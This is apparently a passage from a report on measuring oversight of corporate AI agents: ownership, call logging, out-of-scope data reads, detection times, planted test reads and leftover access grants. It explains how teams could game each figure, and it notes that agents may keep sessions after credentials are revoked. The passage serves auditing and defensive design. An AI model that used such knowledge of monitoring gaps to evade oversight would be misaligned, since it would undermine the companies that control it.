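The easiest way to raise the share of agents with an owner is to leave unowned agents out of the inventory, so the denominator should be the agents found by an independent search. Reporting the largest number of agents assigned to any one owner would expose a manager who agreed to own 40 agents without knowing what they do, and comparing the list of owners with the personnel register would expose departed employees who remain on it.

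A high overall share of logged calls can hide poor logging of the agents that matter most. Suppose 1.2 million of this quarter's 1.8 million calls come from a customer chatbot that reads only public help pages, and the company logs all of them. If only 60,000 of the other 600,000 calls have a full log, coverage is 70% overall but 10% for the other agents, including the invoice agent. The report should give a separate figure for agents that can spend money or read sensitive data. It should also define "full", because default settings can leave out tool results or cut long requests, and a team could count these partial logs as full.

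Reading outside an agent's declared data classes can be measured only where a context log exists. A team with a high figure could lower it by switching off logging for its worst agent, so the figure is meaningful only alongside the line above it. An owner could also lower the figure by declaring every data class as needed, so the page should show the number of declared classes.

Time to detection includes only incidents that someone detected, so a company that finds nothing has no slow times to report, and an incident that stays hidden for a year doesn't affect the figure until someone finds it. The median also hides slow cases. If five incidents took 1 hour, 2 hours, 3 hours, 1 day and 54 days to find, the median is 3 hours, so the table gives the longest time too. Someone could also understate the time by starting the clock at the alert instead of at the first improper read. In Delinea's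 survey, some employees who had seen an AI tool access more than they expected never reported it, and those cases would have no detection time to count.

Planted tests give a fairer measure. The company could, for example, have a test agent read 20 harmless marked files outside its declared classes during the quarter, without warning the monitoring team. If the team notices 14 of these reads within a day, the report should say "14 of 20" as well as giving the average time for the 14. The tests have to vary, or the team will write a rule that finds only the marked files.

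The share of leftover grants falls if nobody marks tasks as finished. This happens with standing agents even when everyone is honest, since a task like the invoice agent's never ends. The company can set each standing grant to expire after a fixed period, such as 90 days, and count it as left over if the owner hasn't renewed it. A team could still lower the count by replacing ten narrow grants with one broad one, which would make the access worse. Revoking a credential also doesn't always stop the agent right away. Some companies in Delinea's survey could revoke credentials at once but needed longer to end the agent's session. An auditor should therefore run the search test described earlier on a sample of revoked grants.

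The agents' owners shouldn't compile this page, because they would be assessing their own work in every line. Internal audit could compile it instead and recalculate a few figures from the raw logs each quarter.

Nandakumara warns against waiting for a complete inventory. He suggests starting with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would hurt the company most, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and limiting it to those. That is sensible advice for the first month, and the page can start with the same agent. A company without a context log should leave the second and third lines blank until it has one, because staff estimates would turn the report back into a survey.
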